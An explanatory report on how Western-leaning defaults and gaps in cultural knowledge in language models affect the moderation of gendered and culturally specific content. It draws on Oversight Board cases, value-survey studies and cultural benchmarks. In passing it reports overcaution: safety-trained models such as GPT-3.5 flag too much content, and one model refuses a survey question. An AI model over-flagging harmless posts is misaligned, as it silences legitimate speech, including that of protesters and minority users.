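# Cultural bias in how language models reason, and what it does to the moderation of gendered and culturally specific content

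## Why does judging harmful content take cultural knowledge?

Content moderation means deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules and what to do about it. Social media companies have long split this work between human reviewers and software, and they now give a growing share of it to large language models, programs that learn to interpret and produce language from very large collections of text. These models tend to reason from the assumptions of a few societies, chiefly English-speaking and Western ones. Those assumptions matter in moderation because whether a sentence is a threat, a joke or a protest often depends on who wrote it, where, and for whom.

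A moderator without local cultural knowledge can mark harmless content as harmful (over-flagging) or fail to mark harmful content (under-protection). Two rulings by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against moderation decisions by Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), show one error each.

### Two decisions of the Oversight Board

In July 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of a man confronting a woman on an Iranian street for not wearing the hijab. The user's Persian caption praised her, attacked the regime, and included a phrase that Meta translated as "it is not far to make you into pieces". According to the Oversight Board's *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street*, an automated classifier flagged the post, and several reviewers then disagreed about it. It stayed up, partly because of a technical error. After a user reported it, Meta's team with regional and language expertise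 took it down as a threat against the man in the video. Linguists the Board consulted read the phrase as figurative, an outburst of anger at oppressors whose power will not last. Meta restored the post after the Board took the case, and the Board overturned the removal on 7 March 2024.

The people who removed the post knew Persian; the larger problem was their instructions. Moderators had to remove any post that contained both a threat and a target, and they had no power to consider whether the threat was credible. The Oversight Board had seen the same problem in an earlier case about the protest chant "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei"). In its response, *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street* (2023), Meta defended this approach by arguing that figurative speech is hard to judge at scale and that the company may lean towards safety when the meaning is unclear.

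The opposite error appears in the Oversight Board's decision *Image of gender-based violence* (1 August 2023). In May 2021 a Facebook user in Iraq posted a photograph of a woman with bruises on her face and body. The Arabic caption joked that her husband had beaten her because she wrote to ask him for a veil and mistyped it as "donkey", and said she got what she deserved. The woman was in fact a Syrian activist, beaten by men believed to be affiliated with the Assad regime. The post had been up for nearly two years when a user reported it three times in February 2023. Meta removed it only after the Board selected the case.

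This second case is weaker evidence of cultural misreading than it looks, because no human moderator at Meta read the post after it was reported. Meta's system closes reports that nobody reviews within 48 hours, and it closed these. Meta's rules also had a gap, since the same caption would have broken no bullying rule if the woman had not been identifiable. Still, a reviewer would have needed to get the pun, connect the caption to the photograph, and understand why a hashtag used mainly by Syrian groups supporting women appeared under a joke about beating one. The Board also worried that Meta's enforcement in Arabic was not sensitive enough to dialect.

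Both cases predate Meta's use of large language models for moderation. In January 2025, the company announced that such models would give a second opinion on some content (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). A wider move to these models followed in 2026.

### Commonsense, norms and context

Commonsense is basic knowledge about everyday life that most people anywhere share. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Lemons are sour." Cultural commonsense is what nearly everyone in a society takes for granted about daily life and behaviour, but outsiders may not know. For example, people in China, India and Vietnam take it for granted that wedding dresses are typically red, which isn't true in Italy or France. People seldom write such things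 down because they assume others already know them, which makes them harder for a system to learn from text.

A social norm is a shared expectation in a society about what behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) gives the example of laughter, which suits a party but not a funeral. A norm comes with pressure to comply, unlike a custom such as the colour of a wedding dress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes enforcement that ranges from disapproving body language and gossip to physical violence, and its examples of norms include rules about suitable clothing for each gender. Much gendered abuse (content that attacks, demeans or threatens people because of their gender) enforces norms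 in this way. The caption about the donkey presents a beating as the proper response to a wife's mistake, and a reader who does not recognise the norm may see only a silly story.

Contextual reasoning means working out what a statement means or does from the speaker, the listener, the situation and the society. The Oversight Board did this in the Iranian case with six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations text on incitement to hatred: the context, the speaker's position, the intent, the content and form of the words, their reach, and the likelihood of harm. The Board's findings could not be drawn from the words alone. The user seemed to support the protest movement and had no authority over anyone. Persian speakers would take the phrase as an expression of strong emotion, and the movement regularly used such forceful language. The Board reasoned that any violence that followed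 would most likely be the regime's retaliation against the user or the woman.

### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Datasets record country and language but not culture, so researchers who test models usually use one of the two as a stand-in for culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality. This choice is mostly practical, because surveys organised by country cover many societies at once. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) defends using country as a pragmatic choice given the available datasets, but concedes that it hides the diversity within each country.

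Language has a different appeal because every message is written in one. Users rarely mention their region or beliefs, as *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out, so language ends up carrying the cultural information by default. This is partly reasonable. Shen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks in Swahili or Japanese which side of the road people drive on. That person probably lives where the language is spoken, so "left" becomes the better guess.

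A question in Spanish can come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. In the moderation cases, this variety within a language causes the most trouble in Arabic. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". Eriksson and colleagues could compare two Arabic-speaking countries unusually cleanly, because people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had rated everyday behaviour on the same Arabic questionnaire. The two countries' ratings differed, and none of the four language models in the study reproduced the difference. Meta's bullying classifier covered what the company called "General Language Arabic", a category that also treats Arabic speakers as a single group.

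Country labels also hide disagreements within a country. The man in the hijab video and the woman he confronts are in the same country, and a model that tries to answer "as Iranians would" about the hijab has to side with one of them. A test organised by country can still show that a model knows less about daily life in Iran than in the United States, but it is poor evidence of whether the model would understand a particular Iranian.

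### How automated moderation works

Moderation starts with a platform's written policy on what it forbids. *Enhancing Content Moderation with Culturally-Aware Models* (Chan, Redondo García and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process, in which algorithms or users flag a post, trained reviewers compare it with the policy, and a final decision follows. Software can also make that decision alone. Automated classifiers now decide what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a human, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024).

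The simplest tool is a keyword list, which flags any post containing a listed word or phrase. It takes little computing power but ignores how the words are used. A list that included "tear to pieces" would flag an Iranian protester's post as well as a stalker's, and a list of slurs would do little to catch a joke whose cruelty lies in its story.

A fine-tuned classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled examples for one decision, such as sexist or not sexist. According to Bernard, platforms have used machine-learning classifiers since around 2016. People label thousands of posts, and training adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match their labels. The model then gives each new post a score, and posts above a threshold count as violations. It typically sees only the examples, not the policy. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection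 Pipeline* that older classifiers may catch a specific insult but miss sarcasm, cultural context or coded language.

A guard model is a language model that already has a broad knowledge of language and is then trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The remaining option is a general language model. The operator puts the policy and the post into the prompt and asks for a verdict, and often for reasons. The policy is easy to change because nobody has to label new examples. But running a general model on every post is slow and expensive, so platforms tend to save large models for the cases that smaller ones handle badly, as Kath and colleagues describe.

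OpenAI advertised GPT-4 for content moderation by saying it could interpret long policies and adapt to updates immediately. Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, was unconvinced after informal tests with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. Those tests are too old to show what models can do now, but the difficulty behind them remains because a model that receives only the text of a post lacks information about whether the writer belongs to the group.

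The tools also differ in where their cultural assumptions come from. A keyword list's assumptions come from whoever wrote it, and a classifier's come largely from the people who labelled its examples. A general language model needs no labels for the task, so its assumptions come mainly from earlier training, where they are harder to find.

### Majority labels

An annotator is a person who labels examples used to train or test a model. Several annotators usually judge each item, and the makers of the dataset keep the majority label as the correct answer. If three out of five call a post sexist, the dataset records "sexist", as it would if all five had agreed. The disagreement is lost unless someone publishes the individual votes.

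Annotators often disagree when abuse is implicit. Kath and colleagues cite a dataset of mostly implicitly toxic statements on which annotators reached only moderate agreement. Some of this disagreement is no doubt due to carelessness, but some reflects real differences in judgement. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object that using a single correct answer assumes that human common sense is the same in everyone.

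Suppose that three annotators live in the United States and two in Iran, and that the two groups read a Persian protest phrase differently. The majority label is then the American reading, and a model that reproduces it gets full marks. Swap the proportions and the same output counts as an error, although nothing about the phrase or the model has changed. (Whose reading ought to win is a moral question, and counting votes does not settle it.)

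Labels also reflect the rules the annotators followed. The Oversight Board warned that when moderators remove figurative statements under a rigid rule, automation trained on their decisions will probably repeat and amplify the mistake.

### Counting the two errors

Once a test set has labels, each of a system's decisions falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a harmful post that the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful post that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless post that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless post that it leaves alone. Three measures follow:

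- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that the system flags. This measures over-flagging.
- Miss rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of harmful posts that the system fails to flag. This measures under-protection.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with errors of either kind.

F1 describes one class at a time, here the harmful posts. Researchers often report Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of all classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The F1 of the harmless class treats harmless posts as the ones to detect, so true negatives become true positives, false positives become false negatives, and false negatives become false positives.

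Take a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts, and two imaginary systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged (TP) | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful posts missed (FN) | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless posts flagged (FP) | 30 | 10 |
| Harmless posts left alone (TN) | 70 | 90 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| F1, harmful class | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| F1, harmless class | 0.78 | 0.82 |
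| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two systems have the same Macro-F1, and the same accuracy, since each classifies 160 of 200 posts correctly. But System A removes three times as many harmless posts as System B, and System B leaves up three times as many abusive ones as System A. Real models also err in opposite directions. Kath and colleagues report a 2025 comparison in which two older instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, flagged too little abuse, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had safety-oriented training on human feedback, flagged too much content.

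Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts also make a system that over-flags look better than it is. If only 100 posts in 10,000 are harmful, System A, at the same error rates, flags 90 of them along with 2,970 harmless ones, or 33 harmless posts for each harmful one. System B flags about 14 harmless posts for each harmful one.

Even the separate error rates can hide a cultural failure when they combine posts from different societies. For example, a system might review 1,000 harmless posts, 900 from the United States and 100 from Iran. If it wrongly flags 5% of the American posts (45) and 55% of the Iranian posts (55), its overall false-positive rate is 10%.

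## Do language models judge from a Western point of view by default?

When a moderation prompt names no society, the model relies on its default assumptions. On value surveys, most language models that researchers have tested answer more like people in English-speaking and Western European countries than like people elsewhere. Recent models, including several from China, still show this tendency, called the Western default. Their answers also change with the wording of a question, so a model's exact position on any scale of values is unreliable.

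### Placing a model on a map of values

Researchers usually test this by giving models a questionnaire written for people. The questions come from the World Values Survey, which has studied people's morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel chose ten items from it that separate societies especially well. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two cover which national goals matter most and which qualities children should learn.

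The survey answers can be summarized on two scales. One runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, conventional family life) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. Each country's average answers place it on a map with these scales as its axes. Countries move slowly on this map. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.9 between one wave of the survey and the next.

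Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o (which they added in a later revision). Their method had four steps:

1. They told the model that it was "an average human being" responding to a survey question, asked the question in English, and allowed only a score or an option as the answer. For all models except GPT-3, they repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen".
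2. They standardised each answer by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation.
3. They combined the ten standardised answers into two coordinates, x and y, with the same weights that produce the map for people, and averaged the results over the different wordings.
4. They measured the straight-line distance from the model to each of 107 countries and territories: d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²).

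GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands, and GPT-4 to New Zealand, Australia and Iceland. Jordan was farthest from each of these models. All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They differed more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend from older to newer versions.

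### What happens when the prompt names a country

Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. They repeated the ten questions, this time specifying that the "average human being" was born and lived in a particular country.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries that the model moved closer to |
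|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For the three newest models, naming the country cut the average distance by more than a third. The average hides some odd results. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra went the same way. In other words, GPT-4o resembled Finns most closely when nobody had asked it to. Its default answers were close to Finnish ones, but it had a poor picture of Finland. (Taiwan did badly either way: it started at 2.40 and ended at 3.94.)

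The study covers one company's models and one prompt language. Tao and colleagues also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations, even though people's answers correlate with their behavior.

### Shampoo, hair and beard

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used far more of the World Values Survey. They collected 1,000 answers per question from an OpenAI GPT model and compared them, on 262 variables, with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar.

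Atari and colleagues also measured how closely the model's answers tracked each nation's average answers across all the questions. For the 49 nations with data, this similarity had a correlation of −0.70 with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, so the model resembled people less the further their culture was from the American one. However, similarity to the model correlated even more strongly (0.85) with income per head and with the United Nations' index of human development. Rich countries and Western countries overlap so much that these figures cannot be used to tell whether the model leans towards Western societies in particular or wealthy ones in general.

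Culture shapes how people reason as well as their opinions, and Atari and colleagues also tested the model's reasoning, using the triad task. In this task, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that belong together. Pairing hair with beard groups them by category, because both are kinds of hair, and psychologists call this analytic thinking. Pairing hair with shampoo groups them by relationship, because one is used on the other, and this is called holistic thinking. Earlier research had found analytic grouping much more common in societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). The researchers gave the model 20 triads in 1,100 runs and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. Its choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

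Researchers asked a language model to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly offered personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies tend to do when they describe themselves. People elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles.

The triad result is relevant to moderation because holistic thinkers give more weight to context. The rule that led Meta's reviewers to remove the Iranian protest video was analytic in much the same sense. The post contained a threat and a target, so the rule classed it as a threat. A model that reasons this way might make the same mistake without being given that rule. But 20 word puzzles are weak evidence for this, and the comparison with humans is loose, since all but one of the 31 groups took the test on a website and were not national samples.

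### Newer models, and models from outside the West

These early results concern models that are now several generations old. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 countries. It asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each option, which gives more information than a single answer. It also scored the map on a different scale, where the average country lies 0.40 from the centre.

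When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models missed the average country by 0.49 to 0.62. A model that always gave the coordinates of the map's centre would have missed by 0.40, so the models' answers for people in general were some way from the middle of the world's values. Naming the country in the prompt reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. That is a large improvement on what Tao and colleagues found, although the two studies asked for different things.

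Even then, Qwen, GPT and Claude placed countries too far towards self-expression, though Gemini did not. Qwen, the Chinese model, had the largest tilt of the four (0.118, against 0.085 for GPT and 0.043 for Claude). Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia: Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Most of these have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. The models' pictures of countries were also 4.5 to 7 years out of date on average, and adding the survey year to the prompt did not help.

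Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the procedure of Tao and colleagues on 12 models, most of them small. Ten gave enough answers to place on the map, and all ten fell on the self-expression side, including four Chinese models (three from the Qwen2.5 family, and Yi-6B). AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, could not be placed because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

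A model's country of origin still makes some difference. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, cite a comparison in which Chinese and American models each partly reflected their home country's values. But *Faithful or evasive?* cites evidence that models group more by how developers trained them to behave than by nationality. Bogdan Gertsen (2026) reports in a news article, *Russian Scientists Studied the Cultural Code of AI*, that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduce the local context more accurately, but that the language of the question affected answers more than the choice of model did. This effect of language is a reason for caution about nearly all the map studies, which put their questions in English even to Chinese and Arabic models.

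"Western" is also a slightly misleading name for the models' default viewpoint, which is better understood as a Western leaning than as the viewpoint of any actual population. In July 2026 *The Economist* gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey, in a test that Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes at length. Most models were secular and self-expressive like the Western democracies, but more so than the countries themselves. xAI's Grok was an exception, with high self-expression but more traditional values than nearly every country. On questions from a survey of American voters, the models' answers resembled those of Democrats. A conservative American may therefore find a model's default almost as foreign as a Jordanian does.

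Not every study finds a Western lean. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which used a different questionnaire in 20 languages, found that models' answers for different countries bunched near the middle. Daryani and colleagues looked for such bunching and found it in only three of eight cases (two axes for each of four models). Bunching may therefore explain some of the models' errors about named countries, but it cannot explain why a model given no country starts from the secular, self-expressive corner.

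### How much of the finding is an artefact of the questions?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' answers to opinion questions can change with the format of the question. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, which would probably not change a person's answer, and in others they asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, yet the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

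Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in pairs of countries. Without a neutral option, its answers also ranked lives by nationality, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They also found that telling a model to answer like people from a given country did not work. The gap between the models' answers and human answers was about six times as large as the gap between countries, and still about twice as large after the researchers optimised the prompt. This comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are, because a national average of thousands of answers tends towards the middle of the scale, while a model that must pick one option often picks one at an end. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the whole spread of answers,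 and naming a country worked well in their test.

When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative, one model, Mistral-7B, moved 2.4 units on the map. That is about as far as GPT-4o's default lies from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, although the changes were mostly small. For each model on each question, Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the variation from random sampling and rewording with the differences between models. The variation from sampling and rewording was larger in 42% of cases.

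That ratio shows that researchers often cannot tell one model from another, but it does not settle whether models lean Western. If every model gave nearly the same very liberal answer about abortion, even slight noise would exceed the tiny differences between models. All the models would still be far from Jordanians' answers, and researchers could still detect that gap.

The evidence supports a general lean much better than it supports exact positions. GPT-4o was closer to Finland than to Andorra by only 0.01, which is too little to matter, and small gaps between two companies' models don't justify conclusions either. Random noise would scatter models all over the map, but they repeatedly fall on the same side of it across different companies, wordings and scoring methods. When Nguyen and Ahmad varied the tone, both alternatives moved the models, on average, further towards secular and self-expression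 values. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

An error that all these tests share could still produce a consistent lean. English prompts are the most obvious possible source, and multiple-choice questions are another. Open-ended answers provide some evidence about the effect of multiple-choice questions. The research initiative CEFE AI put 150 questions about grief, relationships and other personal problems to 27 models, according to *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, a 2026 article from *The Economist*. The models brought up religion in 5–16% of their answers, while the people CEFE AI surveyed thought religious ideas would be relevant in 45–59% of cases. Because the answers were open-ended, the order of options or the lack of a neutral option cannot explain this gap.

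Forced choice is also less of a problem when testing a model for moderation than when studying its values. If GPT-4o would otherwise stay neutral, a test that forbids neutrality misrepresents its opinions. But a moderation system has to either leave a post up or take it down, unless it can pass the post to a person, so the lean that appears under forced choice is the one that affects users. Instability is a separate fault in a moderator, because whether a post stays up shouldn't depend on the tone of the instructions.

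*Implicit bias in digital health* points out that the survey's questions are public, so models may have done well on named countries by memorising answers during training. Matching a country's average answers is also of limited use for judging a single post. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues tested, the models placed Iran the most accurately, with an average error of 0.09. But the survey's ten questions, on subjects such as God, abortion and petitions, don't cover how Iranians curse the powerful, so a model could answer them all as Iranians do and still mistake the protester's phrase for a threat.

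## How well do models know and reason about everyday life in different societies?

A model can know what people in a country value without knowing how they live. To catch the joke in a caption or the exaggeration in a threat, a moderator has to know what people there eat, what they give at weddings and how they curse. The best models now answer most direct questions about daily life correctly, even for some countries on which models did very badly in 2024. They do much worse when they have to answer without a list of options, combine several local facts, or work out from hints which society a question is about.

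### Three ways to get a question wrong

A wrong answer about daily life can have different causes:

- The model lacks the fact. Asked for a common snack for preschool children in Ethiopia, it has nothing to go on and makes something up.
- The model has the fact but doesn't use it. A user who has mentioned buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac asks what temperature a picture shows. The model could say that the user is probably French and that French people use Celsius, yet it answers in Fahrenheit.
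- The model fills a gap with another society's habit. Asked what colour a bride traditionally wears in India, it says white.

A model could misjudge the Iranian protester's caption in any of these ways. The phrase might never have appeared in the model's training data. The model might explain the phrase correctly when asked about Persian idioms and still flag the post. Or it might interpret the words as an English speaker would, as a threat to cut someone to pieces. Each failure leads to the post's removal and counts as one error in an accuracy score, so distinguishing the causes requires specially designed tests.

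### The gap in 2024

*BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 models 500 everyday questions about each of 16 countries and regions. Native speakers wrote the questions, which cover food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. Five people from each place answered every question, and a model's short answer counted as correct if it matched one of theirs. On average, the models scored 79.22% on the United States in English, 69.08% on Spain in Spanish, 50.78% on Iran in Persian and 12.18% on Ethiopia in Amharic.

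These figures depend on both knowledge of a country and command of its language. A model with poor Amharic would fail the Ethiopian questions even if it knew what Ethiopians eat, and the models did do better in English for languages with little text online. Comparing the two Koreas avoids this problem better because the questions about both were in Korean. GPT-4 scored 31.63 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, a gap that poor Korean can't explain.

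Shen and colleagues tested eight models on China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Each question had about four options, and topics included which side of a car the driver sits on. When asked in English, GPT-4 got 85% right for China and 81% for both the United States and India, but only 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran.

They also translated the questions. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 69% in English and 42% in Hindi, and it did better in English even on questions about India (79% against 59%). On questions about the United States, its score fell from 78% in English to 38% in Hindi. The English score shows that the model had most of those facts, so much of the drop came from having to access them in Hindi. Shen and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a different task, in which they removed the country's name from a sentence and asked GPT-4 to supply it. The model did better on Kenya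 in Swahili (61%) than in English (45%), perhaps because the language itself was a clue.

Naming a culture can also interfere with a model's knowledge of facts that don't depend on culture, such as that lemons are sour. When Shen and colleagues attached a particular culture to general truths of this kind, models had more trouble verifying them. When asked where such a truth holds, models tended to name a few dominant countries. Cultural prompting may therefore reduce accuracy if naming a less familiar country makes a model less likely to accept things that are true everywhere.

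### Choosing an answer and recalling one

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEND to 33 pairings of language and place and invited other teams to compete on it. On the new multiple-choice questions, the best team averaged 94.81%, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt averaged 92.69%. On the new short-answer questions, the best team and GPT-4.1 both averaged 59.5%.

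Each multiple-choice option represents a different country or region, so a model that answers wrongly has always picked another society's habit, though it may have been guessing. GPT-4.1 did this on about 3% of the questions about France and 15% of those about Morocco. Its accuracy on short-answer questions varied far more between countries. When asked in Arabic, it scored 64.6% on Egypt, 61.4% on Saudi Arabia and 31.2% on Morocco. The scores were closer together in English, but Morocco's was still the lowest at 43.4%. A platform that tests its system on Arabic as a whole, without separating countries, could easily miss these differences.

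The short-answer scores are probably too low, because the scoring program accepts only answers that match a list of accepted answers almost word for word. In one study, human checkers scored the Persian answers 18 points higher than the program did. Even so, recall is closer to moderation than multiple choice is, because a moderator has to interpret a post without being given a set of possible readings.

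Progress on the original BLEND questions is harder to judge. GPT-4.1 scored 80.2% on the United States and 35.4% on Ethiopia in Amharic. The American score is close to the 2024 average and the Ethiopian score is almost three times the 2024 average, but those averages included much weaker models. Some newer systems did suspiciously well. One scored 97.8% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 100% on China, but averaged only 59.5% on the new questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that GPT-5 and Gemini had trained on BLEND, which has been public since 2024. The system with the 97.8% score also looked up answers in a collection of documents, which may have contained the BLEND answers. In either case, a recent model's high score on the original questions is poor evidence that it knows the country.

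### Combining several facts

Tests of cultural knowledge seldom control how much reasoning a question takes. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) finds this weakness in many earlier tests. Examples include CulturalBench, which has about 1,700 English questions on 45 countries and regions, and ArabCulture, a 2025 set of about 3,500 questions that native speakers wrote about 13 Arab countries. If a model scores lower on Yemen than on Egypt in such a test, the questions about Yemen may have required more reasoning.

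Macaron avoids this by using the same 100 question templates everywhere. Two native speakers in each of 20 countries filled in the blanks with local foods, people and customs, first in English and then in their own language. The wrong options had to be plausible within the same culture, so that a model couldn't just eliminate the foreign ones. Three other native speakers then answered every question, and all three chose the same option 90.9% of the time.

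Gemini 3 Flash, set to reason step by step before answering, scored 89.5% in English and 89.1% in the local languages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81.3% and 80.2%, and GPT-5 Chat scored 79.0% and 78.2%. The gap was larger for weaker models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 54.2% in English and 43.4% in the local languages.

One of the hardest templates lists four gifts and asks how many of them suit a wedding in a given country. The 21 models averaged 37.52% on it, when guessing would give 25%. Suppose that an annotator fills it in for China with a red envelope of money, a tea set, a clock and an umbrella. To answer correctly, a model would have to take these steps:

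1. Recognise that the question concerns Chinese weddings, and not what makes a nice present in general.
2. Recall what each gift means there. Money in a red envelope is a standard present and a tea set is fine. But in Mandarin "to give a clock" sounds like an expression for seeing a parent through their last days, and "umbrella" sounds like a word for coming apart.
3. Apply those meanings to the occasion. Death and separation are bad omens for a marriage, so the clock and the umbrella are unsuitable.
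4. Count the remaining gifts and answer "two".

A model that pictured a British wedding instead would probably accept the clock and answer "three".

The counting is easy, but a single misjudged gift makes the answer wrong. If a model judges each gift correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, though two opposite mistakes can also cancel out and give the right count. So a low score on this template doesn't show that models know little about wedding gifts. The five hardest templates all ask "how many", while the easiest, which asks what country a surname suggests, needs only one association and had an average score of 92.51%.

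Moderators rarely have to count, but they do have to put facts together, as the Iraqi post about the beaten woman required.

Elsetohy and colleagues also turned each question into one true statement and one false one. The reasoning models judged 78.4% of single statements correctly, but judged both statements correctly in only 62.1% of pairs. For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the figures were 56.6% and 18.2%. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. A model can score below that if it favours one answer, since always answering "true" gets half the statements right but none of the pairs. A moderation model with the same bias would flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, whatever it knew about the country.

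### When nobody names the country

Macaron's questions usually mention the country or culture they are about. People seldom mention this when they ask questions, so for *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) told their question writers to leave out explicit hints about it. The benchmark has 2,610 problems in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions. One example, in Chinese, requires a model to work out which festival falls in late August, recall its customs and the meanings of different flowers, and give a suitable reply.

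Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.48%. Without search it scored 37.89%, so some of its errors came from missing facts that it could look up. GPT-5 scored 37.59% and Claude Opus 4 36.70%, both without search. These models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The scores are also low by design. Lin and colleagues tried draft problems on three older models, and human annotators tried to make a problem harder if at least two of those models solved it. The researchers then dropped every problem that all 15 tested configurations got right. The 44.48% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Gemini 2.5 Pro fails in ordinary use. Some of the questions may also be flawed. The annotator for Japanese, one of the hardest languages in the test, was a Chinese national who had lived in Japan for a year.

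When Lin and colleagues translated the problems into English, Gemini's score fell from 44.48% to 36.40%, whereas in Macaron, using English did not lower scores. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the language of a question is a clue to where the user lives. Translation removes that clue, which matters much more when the question doesn't name the country.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use the cultural context they can infer. They chose units of measurement because these have a right answer in nearly every country. In each conversation, the user gives clues such as the name of a local shop or a phone number in the local format, then asks about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price in a picture.

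When asked directly where the user came from, the best model in each family was right about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. These models chose the right units much less often. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best models' units became about as accurate as their guesses about the country. They could identify both the country and its units, but had failed to connect the two without the instruction. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still made more mistakes with units after this instruction.

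The same experiment complicates the idea of a Western default, because it shows that a model can assume a user is American without assuming American habits. With no clues about the user's country, most models declined to guess it, and those that did guess named the United States most often. Yet they preferred metric units, which Americans don't use in daily life.

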